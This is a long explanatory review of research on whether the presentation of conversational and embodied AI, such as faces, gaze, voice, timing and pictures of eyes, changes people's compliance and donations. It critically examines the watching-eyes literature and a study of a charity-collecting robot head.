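# How the presentation of conversational and embodied AI affects compliance and persuasion

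## What are presentation cues, and why might they change what people do?

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in everyday language, by text or voice. Embodied AI adds a body, either an animated figure on a screen or a physical robot. Designers decide what such a system tells people, and also how it looks and sounds, what it is called and how fast it answers. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether looks, sound, name and speed change what people do, or only what they think of the machine.

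*Presentation cues* are features of how a message reaches people, as opposed to what it says. For example, a charity might ask travellers in a railway station, "Would you give two euros to the children's hospital?" On Monday the question appears on a screen as plain text. On Tuesday a still picture of a face appears above it. On Wednesday a small robot holds the screen and turns its head and eyes towards whoever walks past. On Thursday a loudspeaker plays the question in a human-sounding voice. The face, gaze and voice are presentation cues, while the *content*, meaning the words, claims and requests that reach the person, stays the same. The robot's turning head is also an example of *contingent behaviour*, which is machine behaviour that depends on what the person does. The loudspeaker changes the *modality*, the channel of the message.

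*Compliance* means doing what someone asks or advises. It is measured by behaviour, so a traveller who finds the robot charming but walks on without dropping a coin in the box has not complied. A *persuasive effect* is the change in an attitude or action compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. In an invented example, 4 in 100 travellers give to a bare collection box, 10 in 100 give when the text is added, and 15 in 100 give when the face is added too. The text has a persuasive effect of 6 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between percentages, and the text and face together have an effect of 11 pp. The face accounts for 5 pp of that effect, which only the comparison between Monday and Tuesday can reveal.

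### Sorting the cues

Researchers use the word "cue" loosely. In *Explicating Cues*, Xu and Liao (2020) found it applied to social signals such as eye gaze, marks of group membership such as names and colours, elements of a message such as language style and delay, and properties of the technology such as navigation buttons. Jasper Feine and three colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) classified the cues used by chatbots and similar systems. They collected cues from earlier studies, grouped them using theories of communication between people, and ran a card-sorting exercise to check that the groups were intuitive (KIT, *Article in the International Journal of Human-Computer Studies published*, 2019).

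Their taxonomy has four categories and ten subcategories, and Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, reprint it with its entries. Verbal cues divide into content and style. Visual cues cover movement, distance, appearance and on-screen signs such as emoticons. Auditory cues cover qualities of the voice and sounds such as laughter. A category called "invisible" holds timing and touch. For questions about compliance a slightly different grouping is handier:

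| Group | Examples | Place in Feine's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal style | formality, dialect, sentence complexity, strength of language | verbal, under style |
| Visual | face, eye and head movement, gestures, clothing, typing indicator | visual |
| Auditory | pitch range, tempo, volume, laughter | auditory |
| Timing | response time, who speaks first | invisible |
| Identity | name, stated age or gender, a label saying that the speaker is a machine | mostly visual, under appearance; no separate entry for the label |

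Identity has its own row because an experimenter can change it with one word without changing anything else. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, similarly used replies prepared in advance and varied whether they were labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

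In a scripted exchange, most of these cues can be separated from content fairly easily. The charity, for example, can change the voice while keeping the same sentence. Verbal style is harder to separate because a friendlier tone needs different words. Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, in *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, hold that verbal cues change only how a conversation unfolds, not its task-related content. That is plausible for a switch from the passive to the active voice, but much less so for small talk, apologies or praise, which add sentences. Feine's taxonomy lists praise and even "tips and advice" as social cues, but they are content under the definition above.

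An early experiment has the same difficulty. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) programmed one computer to use assertions and commands, with high confidence, and another to use questions and suggestions, with low confidence. They regarded the underlying information as constant. But an adviser's confidence is information too, since people reasonably take it as a sign of how good the advice is. In the station, "Give two euros" and "Perhaps you'd like to give something?" differ as requests, not only in tone.

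Conversation makes a cue's effect harder to isolate. If a warm voice leads people to stay longer and ask more questions, they will also hear more arguments. The *direct effect* of a cue is its effect with the conversation held constant, while its *total effect* includes the changes it causes in the conversation. The two can differ little for a recorded station announcement but a great deal for a chatbot that composes each reply afresh, and experimenters need special designs to separate them.

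Cues also tend to appear together. Seeger and her co-authors describe an experiment in which the human-like chatbot had both a human name and a more human writing style, so nobody can tell which one produced the result. Their own online experiment suggests that the effects of cues do not simply add up. Nonverbal cues alone, such as emoticons and delayed replies, lowered *anthropomorphism*, here the attribution of human traits to the machine, but combining them with verbal or identity cues raised it.

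### Why a cue might change behaviour

The *watching-eyes effect* is the proposed tendency to behave more generously or honestly when a picture of eyes is in view, and it has its own experimental literature. One explanation is that eyes, even in a photograph, make people concerned about their reputation, which depends partly on whether others see them as generous or mean. If so, eyes should help a charity but do little for a shop, because buying shampoo doesn't improve anyone's reputation. Eyes should also matter most when the traveller is otherwise alone, and a voice without eyes should have less effect unless it suggests that somebody is listening.

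It is less clear whether a machine counts as an audience. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that people can treat artificial agents much like humans in practical matters, but show them less moral and prosocial concern. This counts only partly against the robot in the station, because the money goes to the hospital, not the robot. Studies also disagree on whether people present themselves in a better light to human-like machines. Seeger and colleagues report that some researchers found this effect from human-like looks, while others found it only from human-like communication.

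A rival account, which does not depend on reputation, is that people treat computers as social actors (often shortened to CASA, for "computers are social actors"). Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, of Stanford University, argued for it in their book *The Media Equation*, and Dourish called the thesis unusual in a review of the same name. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) makes the strongest version of the claim, that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, out of habit. They are polite to computers, return favours to them and apply gender stereotypes to them. Nass and Moon denied that people do this because they believe computers are human. If they are right, a few crude cues should be enough to make people respond socially, realism should add little, and labelling the computer as a machine should not stop the response.

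The experiment with the confident and hesitant computers supports the point about crude cues. Nass and colleagues used a personality test to class 48 participants as dominant or submissive, and randomly assigned each to one of the two computers for a problem-solving task. Participants recognised the computer's "personality" from scripted text alone. They rated the computer as more competent when its personality resembled their own, and were more satisfied with their own performance after working with it. These findings come from questionnaires, and the researchers did not measure whether participants took more advice from the computer they preferred.

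This habit may be fading, as Heyselaar (2023) argues in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the effect, while older adults, particularly those between 43 and 51, still did. Experience with chatbots may also matter. Morana (2019), in *Workshop*, a set of slides on chatbot design, describes a laboratory experiment in which response time changed how much novices felt they were in the presence of someone, with a medium delay working best, but made no significant difference to experienced users. So a cue that worked in 2000 may not work on people who have talked to machines since childhood, though everyone could be a novice again with a new kind of machine.

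The *elaboration likelihood model*, a standard theory in the psychology of persuasion, predicts when cues will influence people. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the model's two routes. People with the motivation and the ability to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. People who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on surface features, such as how attractive the speaker is. Attitudes formed through the peripheral route tend to be less stable. The model therefore predicts that faces and voices matter most to hurried people with little at stake, and that the quality of the argument matters more as the stakes rise. For example, a cue should sway a traveller rushing to catch a train more than a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

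In the two-route model, the number of arguments is a peripheral cue, even though it is part of a message's content, so "peripheral" and "presentation" do not mean the same thing. Not everyone accepts the two routes. Vonschallen and colleagues explain that in the heuristic-systematic model, people can use careful thought and mental shortcuts at the same time, while in the "unimodel", they weigh arguments and cues as evidence in a single process. If the unimodel is right, a careful thinker could still respond to a cue that seemed relevant, such as a label naming the speaker as a specialist.

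Cues can also backfire. *Reactance* is the urge to resist when we feel that someone is restricting our freedom to choose. A robot that follows people with its eyes might seem attentive or pushy, and if it seems pushy, people should refuse its requests or walk around the stand. If reactance is the cause, a cue should do the most harm where it adds pressure, and a visible, easy way to say no should reduce that harm. Pressure may not repel everybody, since dominant participants in the 1995 study liked the commanding computer better than the hesitant one, although liking an adviser is different from obeying it.

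Finally, some people believe that machines are more objective than humans, a rule of thumb that researchers call the machine heuristic. This reverses the earlier predictions for tasks that look like calculation, where a flat voice and a label saying the adviser is a machine should help, and a human face should hurt. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, similarly reason that in finance a machine-like style may seem more professional than a chatty one. Their experiment with 1,256 people and a financial adviser mostly found the opposite. Participants who perceived the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, both emotionally and in its competence, and through that trust saw less risk in its advice. Among participants who knew a lot about finance, however, perceived human-likeness went with a greater sense of risk. This evidence is indirect. The researchers measured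 perceived human-likeness as a reaction, so a trusting disposition could explain both why some participants saw the adviser as more human-like and why they trusted it more. People who see less risk in advice also may not follow it.

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same crowd. The robot's gaze may shame one traveller into giving and annoy another into leaving, leaving no average effect. An average effect near zero can therefore mean either that no mechanism is at work or that two are cancelling out. Reani and colleagues cite an experiment that found opposite effects in different people, in which human-like eyes on gambling machines made the gamble seem riskier to those who felt powerless and less risky to those who felt powerful.

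### What experimenters count

Much of the research on human-like design does not measure behaviour. Most of the studies reviewed by Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl measured trust, liking, the feeling that someone is present or similar impressions. These impressions can help explain why a cue works, but a cue can raise all of them without changing compliance.

Attitude scales come closer to measuring behaviour. Participants state their agreement with a claim, often from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference in points between those who received the message and the control group. Scales can detect shifts too small to show in behaviour, which makes them sensitive but means that a measured effect may not change what anyone does. Counting the requests people follow is blunter, because it records only whether someone did the exercise, took the advice or signed the form. Other measures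 fall in between. Vonschallen and colleagues describe a study in which 113 people divided up resources, talked with a chatbot and could then change the division. The outcome was how far they moved towards the chatbot's recommendation.

Any of these outcomes is hard to interpret if people overlooked the cue, so careful studies include a *manipulation check*, which measures whether people noticed the cue as intended. Morana reports a test of typing indicators, which show that a reply is on its way. People rated how clearly the chatbot had signalled a coming message on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 2.6 without an indicator and 6.8 and 6.9 with the two versions of it. People clearly noticed the indicators, but these ratings don't show whether they then behaved differently.

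Donations need two figures. The *share of givers* is how many people give anything, and the *average gift* is how much the givers give. The total is the number of people times the share of givers times the average gift, so it can rise through either. In the invented station, with 100 travellers a day:

| Presentation | Share of givers | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10% | €2.00 | €20 |
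| Still face | 15% | €1.67 | €25 |
| Robot that looks | 15% | €2.00 | €30 |
| Human-sounding voice | 10% | €3.00 | €30 |

The robot and the voice raise the same sum, but the robot brings in five more givers, while the voice raises the average gift from the usual ten by €1. With the face, the average gift can fall without anyone becoming less generous, if the ten people who would have given anyway still give €2 each and five reluctant newcomers give €1 each. The voice's higher average could come from a single large gift, since nine gifts of €2 and one of €12 also make €30. Comparing the share of givers with the average gift can also help to tell the theories apart. Bystanders can see whether someone gives but often not how much, so a concern for reputation should show up mainly in the share of givers.

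## Do pictures of eyes make people more generous or honest?

Pictures of eyes are among the easiest presentation cues to test, because they add no words to a request and an experimenter can quickly swap them for a picture of flowers. Psychologists have tried them on computer screens, honesty boxes, charity buckets and lost letters, but still disagree about whether the watching-eyes effect exists.

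### The dictator game and the coffee room

In the *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one player (the "dictator") some money and asks how much, if any, to pass to a second player, who must accept the decision. The players are usually anonymous, so the dictator gains neither money nor reputation by giving. Many dictators give anyway. Some researchers concluded that people are generous for reasons unrelated to reputation. Others suspected that even anonymous dictators feel, to some degree, that somebody might find out.

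Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested that suspicion by changing what players saw and heard without changing how anonymous they really were. Some played on a computer that displayed stylised eyespots, and some wore earmuffs that muffled the sounds of other people. Almost twice as many players gave money when the computer displayed eyespots. The earmuffs appeared to make people less generous, as a concern for reputation would predict, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

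Privacy is hard to study in a laboratory because participants know that a researcher will look at the results. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, therefore tested pictures of eyes in a coffee room at the University of Newcastle, where 48 members of the psychology division could pay for drinks through an honesty box. A notice at eye height listed the prices. Each week for ten weeks, the researchers put a new picture in the notice's banner, alternating between flowers and eyes that looked straight at the reader. The instructions stayed the same, other people were unlikely to see who paid, and none of the drinkers reported knowing what the pictures were for. The researchers couldn't count cups, so they divided the money in the box by the litres of milk used.

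People paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk in weeks with pictures of eyes (£0.417) as in weeks with pictures of flowers (£0.151). Payments rose every time eyes replaced flowers and fell every time the flowers returned. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 90 such experiments (p = 0.011).

The multiple is so large partly because payments were so low in the weeks without eyes. Even in the weeks with eyes, the box took in less than 50p, the price of one coffee, per litre of milk. The comparison also rests on only five weeks of each kind, so a couple of colleagues paying off debts in one week could have shifted it noticeably. Money per litre can't show whether more people paid or the same people paid more.

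Terence Burnham and Brian Hare (2007) tested whether a picture of a robot with human-like eyes makes people more generous. According to the magazine Reason, they enlisted 96 Harvard Business School students for a public-goods game. In each of six rounds, four students received ten tokens each, to keep or to put into a shared account. The experimenters doubled the shared tokens and split them equally among the four. A student got back only half of each token he or she put in, so each did better by holding back, although the group did best when everybody contributed. Half of the students had a picture on their screens of Kismet, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose human-like eyes are set in a plainly mechanical head. These students contributed 29% more than the others.

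Of the early studies, this one came closest to testing a machine as an audience, and it suggests that the eyes need not appear to be a person's. But it only compared students who saw Kismet on the screen with students who didn't. The robot may also have amused them or made the game feel friendlier, and a picture of it with its eyes shut would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Collecting for charity

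Paying for coffee is an obligation, and someone who skips it might fear a telling-off. Giving to charity is optional, which makes it a harder test. In 2012 Powell, Roberts and Nettle, in *Eye Images Increase Charitable Donations*, chose a British supermarket for this reason, since most of its customers walked past the charity buckets without giving. The researchers put a pair of cartoon eyes on three of the buckets behind the checkouts and a row of three stars on the other three. (They avoided a pair of stars because two stars might look like eyes.)

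Over 11 weeks the buckets with eyes collected £7.90 per thousand customers, and the buckets with stars £5.48. Powell and her co-authors report a difference of 48%, although these averages differ by 44%. The gain was 59% when a checkout had relatively few customers in a given week and 28% when it had many, mostly because the buckets with stars did especially badly in quiet weeks. The buckets with eyes collected about a quarter of a penny more per customer, or £183.86 in all.

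This experiment has an advantage over the coffee room experiment because both kinds of bucket stood in the same shop in the same week, so a cold spell or a payday affected both. Its weakness is that the stickers stayed on the same buckets for all 11 weeks. The analysis counts each bucket in each week as a separate result, 66 in all, but a bucket next to a chatty cashier would have the same advantage every week. In effect, three buckets did better than three others, which is much weaker evidence than 66 separate results would be.

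Mathias Ekström's experiment in Swedish supermarkets was less encouraging. Customers there return cans and bottles to a machine, then choose whether to keep the refund or donate it. According to Powell and colleagues, eyes on the machine made no difference to donations overall, but donations were about 30% higher on days with relatively few people in the shop. A result that appears only in part of the data deserves some suspicion, because there are many ways to divide the data and one may show an effect by chance. But Powell's team set out to look for the same pattern in a different shop and found it, which is stronger evidence.

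A study at a children's museum in Charlottesville had the best choice of comparison pictures. Caroline Kelsey's team rotated four signs behind a transparent donation box over 28 weeks, showing eyes, a nose, a mouth or a chair. According to the University of Virginia (2018), more than 34,000 adults and children passed through, and the eyes brought in $12 a week on top of the usual $15. The nose and mouth are also parts of a face, so those signs should have worked as well as the eyes if any reminder of a human being made people generous.

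With some 1,200 visitors a week, the 80% rise in donations comes to about one cent per visitor. If the team gave every sign equal time, the eyes were behind the box for seven weeks and brought in about $84 extra, which a few visitors with banknotes could account for.

### Experiments that found nothing

Stefanie Northover and three colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses. Northover's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology says that one covered the amount people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 people) and the other the share who gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 people). Neither found a significant effect. *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) reports effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.13, where zero means no difference.

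Northover also worried about the exceptions researchers kept reporting. In one study, eyes affected men but not women. In others, they worked only on people who weren't angry, only when the other person was in the participant's own group, only when they appeared briefly, only in quiet places, or only in busy ones. Hardly anybody had replicated these findings. Even if pictures of eyes have no effect, a researcher who checks enough subgroups will usually find one in which they seem to work, and it will be a different one each time.

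Field experiments also failed to find an effect. For *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect* (2017), Manesi and Pollet dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, some well-off and some poor, to see how many people would send them on. The envelopes carried stylised eyes, flowers or, in two of the three experiments, no picture. Eyes did not significantly affect how many letters came back, in rich or poor neighbourhoods. For *Stylized and photographic eye images do not increase charitable donations* (2017), Lennon, Grant and Montrose gave away cakes and invited donations. They compared an evil eye, an eye of Horus, an all-seeing eye and a photograph of a human eye with a geometric shape and a blank. People gave similar amounts in every condition.

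Some later tests were *preregistered*, which means the researchers filed their predictions before they had the results, so they couldn't quietly adjust them afterwards. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021), Rotella, Sparks and colleagues had 355 Canadian students play a dictator game with ten dollars. One group saw eyespots just before deciding, one saw none, and one knew that the other players would see each decision on a board at the end. All three groups gave about the same amount.

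The eyes didn't increase giving, but this experiment was a poor test of their effect. Students in the public group didn't give more either, although they felt more watched. The median player in every group gave exactly half, which left little room for an increase.

In *“Watching Eyes” Do Not Strengthen the Behavioral Intention of Donating Blood* (2023), Otsubo, Masuda and Yamaguchi ran a preregistered test with a much larger sample of 1,408 Japanese adults. Participants read an essay about the importance of giving blood or about something neutral, then looked at an eye-like picture or a control picture while reporting how willing they were to give blood. The eyes made no significant difference after either essay. The study measured intentions, not actual donations.

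A later meta-analysis, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), did find a small but statistically significant effect. It pooled 216 effects from 91 articles on bad behaviour and moral judgement as well as generosity. For yes-or-no behaviour, eyes multiplied the odds of the behaviour by about 1.26. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise pay for their coffee, this would raise the number to 24. For amounts and ratings, the difference was about an eighth of a standard deviation, too small to detect without a large experiment.

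A pooled average like this is too high if researchers don't publish studies that fail to find an effect. One such study is a master's thesis at McMaster University by Adam Sparks, who ran three economic games in which eyes never made players more generous than pictures of landscapes did, and once made them significantly less generous. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between published and unpublished results, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could include only the unpublished studies they found. Even if their average is exactly right, the near-tripling of payments in the coffee room is not a sensible forecast for other honesty boxes.

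### More givers, or bigger gifts?

One defence of the effect is that researchers were measuring the wrong outcome. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) noted that in the original experiment more players gave something and the mean donation also rose. To test these two results separately, they gave 118 Newcastle students £5 each in coins, put each student behind a curtain, and asked how much they wanted to leave for another student. Posters in the room asked people not to eat or drink, and showed either a pair of eyes or the university's logo.

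With the eyes, 80% of students gave something, against 63% with the logo. But those who gave tended to give less, because fewer of them gave more than half of their money (9% against 22%). The average donation across all students hardly changed. Nettle's team suggested that eyes make people avoid extremes, because it is better to seem neither stingy nor foolishly generous when someone appears to be watching. When they pooled this experiment with six others, 887 people in all, they found the same pattern: 79.4% gave something with eyes and 73.4% without, and the average donation was practically the same.

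Some replications had already failed, but this distinction was not just an excuse for them. Haley and Fessler had noted in 2005 that most of their result came from more people giving. The distinction also changed the interpretation of one failed replication. Raihani and Bshary had reported in 2012 that eyes did not raise donations in an online game, but Nettle and colleagues found that 90.2% of the players had given something with eyes and 79.9% without. However, a third group had seen flowers, and the difference is not statistically significant when that group is included in the comparison.

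Northover's meta-analysis of the share of people who give found no significant effect of eyes, even though it covered far more people than the seven earlier studies. It should have found an effect if eyes mainly turn non-givers into givers. An experiment with moving eyes then produced something closer to the opposite pattern.

Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It’s not you (well, it is a bit you), it’s me*, recruited 960 people online and gave each of them $2, some of which they could donate to a charity of their choice. For every cent a participant donated, the experimenters gave one cent less, so the charity received the same amount either way. Participants could gain nothing by donating except feeling good or looking good. One group saw a grey circle while deciding. Another saw a 26-second video loop of real eyes that looked out at the participant and down at the keyboard. The rest saw the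 eyes but could switch them off.

The share of givers was 51.8% with the circle and 57.3% with the eyes, which was not a significant difference once the researchers allowed for making several comparisons. The mean donation, however, rose from $0.25 to $0.33. Dividing these means by the share of givers yields the average gift, so the two experiments can stand side by side:

| Experiment | Share of givers, without and with eyes | Average gift | Mean over everybody |
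|---|---|---|---|
| Posters in a laboratory, 2013 | 63% and 80% | £2.44 and £1.98 | £1.54 and £1.58 |
| Moving eyes online, 2024 | 52% and 57% | just under $0.50 and just under $0.60 | $0.25 and $0.33 |

In Newcastle, the eyes led more people to give, but the gifts were smaller. Online, most of the gain came from larger gifts. The 2024 result is not strong evidence by itself, because the rise in the mean only just passed the corrected threshold on a test that looked only for an increase. Oddly, 59% of the participants who could switch the eyes off did so, yet they gave as much as those who left them on. Grossman and Levy conclude that the effect lingers after the eyes have gone, but something other than the sense of being watched may have raised donations, such as the surprise of seeing a video at all. The researchers planned a group with still eyes but never ran it, so the effect of the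 movement is unknown. A recorded loop also can't turn towards anyone as a robot can.

The claim that pictures of eyes increase the share of people who give without changing the amounts given has not held up well, but the two figures are still worth reporting separately.

### Did the failures happen in the wrong places?

Daniel Nettle, one of the researchers behind the coffee-room experiment, answered the critics in a 2022 blog post, *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*. He had just read two books that presented the experiment as a charming finding that failed to replicate, and he objected that nobody had repeated it. He expects eyes to work under four conditions: the task is real, people don't know that they are in an experiment, few real eyes are around, and few people would do the right thing unprompted. Most of the failures came from games in which participants knew that a researcher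 was studying them and were generous to begin with. He added that Northover's meta-analyses left out the coffee room and the field experiments modelled on it.

This is a fair objection to those meta-analyses. A hundred dictator games can't show that pictures of eyes have no effect above an honesty box, and at least half of Rotella's students gave away half of their money, which illustrates Nettle's point about generous participants. But laboratory failures do count against the broader idea that made the effect famous, that people respond to eyes automatically wherever they see them. Nettle was willing to give up that idea and defend the narrower claim.

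Nettle drew up the full list of conditions after the results were in, and it fits the successes partly because he wrote it with them in mind. The lost letters are a better test, because whoever picked one up was doing a real task, did not know about the experiment, and may well have been alone in the street. The cake stall also seems to meet at least the first of his conditions. Nettle wrote that he knew of no failed replication that met all four, but Rotella and colleagues include among the failures a 2015 field study in which Brudermann and three colleagues looked at newspapers sold on an honour system, a setup much like the coffee box.

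A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that too many people returned the letters anyway, or that the newspaper stands were too busy. But nobody has specified how few passers-by there must be, or how low the rate of good behaviour must be, so almost any failure can be blamed on the wrong conditions. Wang and colleagues also compared types of experiment and found no significant difference between them, whereas Nettle's argument implies that field studies should show a stronger effect. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because such comparisons often miss real differences.

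Crowding is the condition with the best record, because researchers predicted its influence before they tested it. A cafeteria study and Ekström's study of recycling machines had hinted that the effect is stronger when fewer people are nearby, so Powell's team looked for a stronger effect at quiet checkouts and found one. Oda and Ichihashi (2016) reported the same pattern for collection boxes in a Japanese tavern. In *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?*, Oda (2019) argued that the meta-analyses were an unfair test of the effect, because they included classroom and online games in which nobody had controlled how many people were nearby. He suggested that a crowd might cancel the effect because people may leave the giving to others or get used to being looked at by real eyes. He thought it less likely that people fail to see the box, since total donations in the tavern rose with the number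 of customers.

Still, the crowding results don't all point the same way. Northover cites the Newcastle group's own littering experiment, *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social or More Normative?* (2013), for an effect that appeared only when many people were around. Kelsey's donation box did well next to the museum's check-in desk, which was not a secluded spot. Oda counted only three studies that had examined crowding and donations together, and two of them measured crowding by how busy a shop was over a day or a week, not by how many people were nearby when someone donated.

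*Reputation Reminders* (Van Lange and Manesi, 2023) proposes a different list of conditions: the eyes must make people feel less anonymous, be in an uncrowded place, appear only briefly and accompany a request that demands little. Only the condition about uncrowded places clearly overlaps with Nettle's list. The condition about small requests would explain why eyes did not increase the return of the "lost" letters Manesi had dropped, since sending on a stranger's letter takes some trouble and earns no thanks. This is a reasonable guess, but it also came after that result.

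Sparks and Barclay proposed in 2013 that eyes work only when seen briefly, because people soon get used to them. Both later joined Rotella and colleagues in a proper test of this idea, uncovering the eyespots just before the decision. The eyes still had no effect. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the coffee room result, since the same 48 people saw the same pair of eyes there for a week at a time.

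Nettle suggests that somebody, or preferably many people, should repeat the honesty-box experiment. His own group can't, because its kitchen no longer has an honesty box and the colleagues know what to expect. The claim that pictures of eyes work in such places therefore still depends on a handful of field studies, several of them from Newcastle, while other studies in similar settings have failed to find the effect.

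### Stopping people from misbehaving

Eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. Rotella and colleagues raise this possibility after reporting their own failure, citing a 2019 meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox. It pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour and found that eyes reduced the risk of it by 35%. Dear and colleagues reasoned that people are more alert to threats than to rewards, so the prospect of getting caught should matter more than the prospect of praise. They made this prediction in response to the disappointing results on generosity, but it is more principled than most such replies because it applies to a whole class of behaviour rather than a convenient subgroup.

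The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. Dear and his co-authors compare it with reviews in which closed-circuit cameras reduced crime by 16%. The two figures cover different offences, so they aren't directly comparable, but pictures of eyes probably appear twice as effective as working cameras partly because some small studies found large effects by chance.

Some of the most striking cases also combine eyes with words. Van Lange and Manesi report that bicycle thefts fell by 62% at places on a university campus where signs showed staring eyes and a warning that somebody was watching. The warning adds content that could deter thieves without the eyes, since they may reasonably conclude from it that the university has started to guard its bicycle racks. To attribute the drop to the eyes, the experimenters would have needed to compare these signs with plain ones carrying the same warning.

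The evidence for honesty in the narrower sense is thin. A laboratory study by Cai and colleagues in 2015 found that a picture of eyes did not affect dishonest behaviour. Wang and colleagues, whose collection of studies was much larger than Dear's, found no significant difference between kinds of behaviour. The idea that eyes prevent harm more reliably than they promote giving is plausible and has a promising average result behind it, but the evidence is not yet strong.

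Even if pictures of eyes reduce bad behaviour, that would support only the claim about honesty. Drinking the department's coffee without paying is petty theft, so the coffee-room result would fit. Walking past a charity bucket is not an offence, so results about litter and bicycle theft don't show that pictures of eyes increase donations.

### Do the eyes make anyone feel watched?

The usual explanation requires that a picture of eyes makes people feel at least somewhat watched. When researchers have asked people about this, the answers haven't supported it. Rotella and colleagues had players rate, from 1 to 7, whether someone was watching how much they gave. The average was 2.39 with eyespots and 2.74 without, so the eyes, if anything, made players feel less watched. But players answered several minutes after seeing the eyes, so a fleeting impression could have faded. In the 2013 experiment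 with posters, more students gave with the eyes than with the logo, but they felt about equally anonymous with both.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, had people only imagine a pair of eyes. They felt more observed and gave more to a charity than people who imagined flowers, but they did not give more to a stranger. Feeling observed did not account for the extra giving.

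Bateson and colleagues had suggested from the start that the reaction might be automatic and unconscious, in which case a questionnaire would miss it. They could be right, since people are often poor judges of what influenced them. But researchers would then lose the simplest manipulation check, and the donations themselves would be the only sign that the eyes triggered the reaction the theory requires.

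Another explanation is that pictures of eyes draw attention to a donation box, and people who look at the box are more likely to put something in it. Bateson and colleagues doubted this for the coffee room, where anybody making a drink would see the notice anyway. Powell and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule it out in their study, since the stickers were on the buckets they wanted people to notice. The best evidence against it is the cafeteria study by Ernest-Jones, Nettle and Bateson (2011), in which people cleared away more litter under posters with eyes even when the posters didn't mention litter and so had no instruction about it for the eyes to draw attention to.

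The museum's pictures of a nose and a mouth are weaker controls than they seem, because eyes attract more attention than other parts of a face. The missing control is a picture that is as eye-catching as a pair of eyes but does not look at anybody. If such a picture raised as much money, a charity could use either, and the designer of a robot that collects donations could replace its face with a flashing light.

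## Does a robot that looks at people and reacts to them collect more money?

Unlike a picture of eyes, a robot with a camera can turn its head when someone walks in, look from one person to another and return a smile. If people give more when they feel watched, such a robot should raise more money than a sticker of eyes on a collection bucket. Several teams have used robots to collect money, but few compared a robot that reacts to people with one that doesn't.

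### One robot head, two buckets

*Socially Contingent Humanoid Robot Head Behaviour Results in Increased Charity Donations* (Wills, Baxter and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that collected money for a British autism charity beside the main entrance of a two-day public event on a university campus. The robot was a SociBot, a head and shoulders with a motorised neck and a face projected from behind. A pedestal raised it to about the height of an adult's head, and a bucket stood in front of it. It recited information from the charity's promotional literature and encouraged people to give.

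The robot had a reactive and a non-reactive version, both with the same script. The reactive version turned towards people as they came into view and, when there were several, switched between them with quarter-second glances. It also blinked, moved its eyebrows, changed the size of its pupils and smiled back at people who smiled. In the non-reactive version, only the lips moved.

The two versions alternated every 15 minutes for 13 hours, so each ran 26 times. At the end of each period, the robot spoke a phrase such as "I feel sleepy", and an experimenter swapped the buckets. Because the versions alternated so often, a lunchtime rush or a shower of rain would have affected both about equally, which avoided the main weakness of the supermarket experiment with cartoon eyes.

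The reactive version collected 32.2% more money than the non-reactive version, but the two buckets together held only £61.41. That works out to about £34.96 for the reactive version and £26.45 for the non-reactive one, a difference of about £8.50, or 33 pence per 15-minute period.

One visitor could account for the whole difference. If someone gave the reactive version a £10 note, everyone else gave it £24.96, which is less than the non-reactive version collected. Even a £5 note could have decided the result, because if the donor had arrived a quarter of an hour later, the note would have gone to the non-reactive version, which would then have collected more (£31.45 to £29.96).

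Chance could easily produce a gap this large even if nobody gave a large sum. Suppose every gift was £1, so that about 35 people gave to the reactive version and 26 to the other. If 61 people each chose a bucket by tossing a coin, they would split at least this unevenly about three times in ten. If every gift was 20p instead, about 300 people would have given, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. Wills and colleagues recorded neither the number of donors nor the size of each gift, for what they call technical reasons, and they report no significance test. Counting the money at every swap would have given them 52 totals, enough for a simple test.

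If each gift were £1, a team would need to collect for roughly 85 hours, rather than 13, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 32%. The experiment was a reasonable pilot, but a difference of 33 pence per period can't support the claim in the paper's title.

It is also unclear which cue would be responsible for any increase in donations. The reactive version moved and the other version hardly did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reacting to people from the effect of moving. A robot that turned its head at random might have collected just as much. The timing of the speech may also have differed. The non-reactive version spoke at fixed intervals, and Wills and colleagues don't specify whether the reactive version did too. If it spoke more often when people were nearby, more of them would have heard the appeal.

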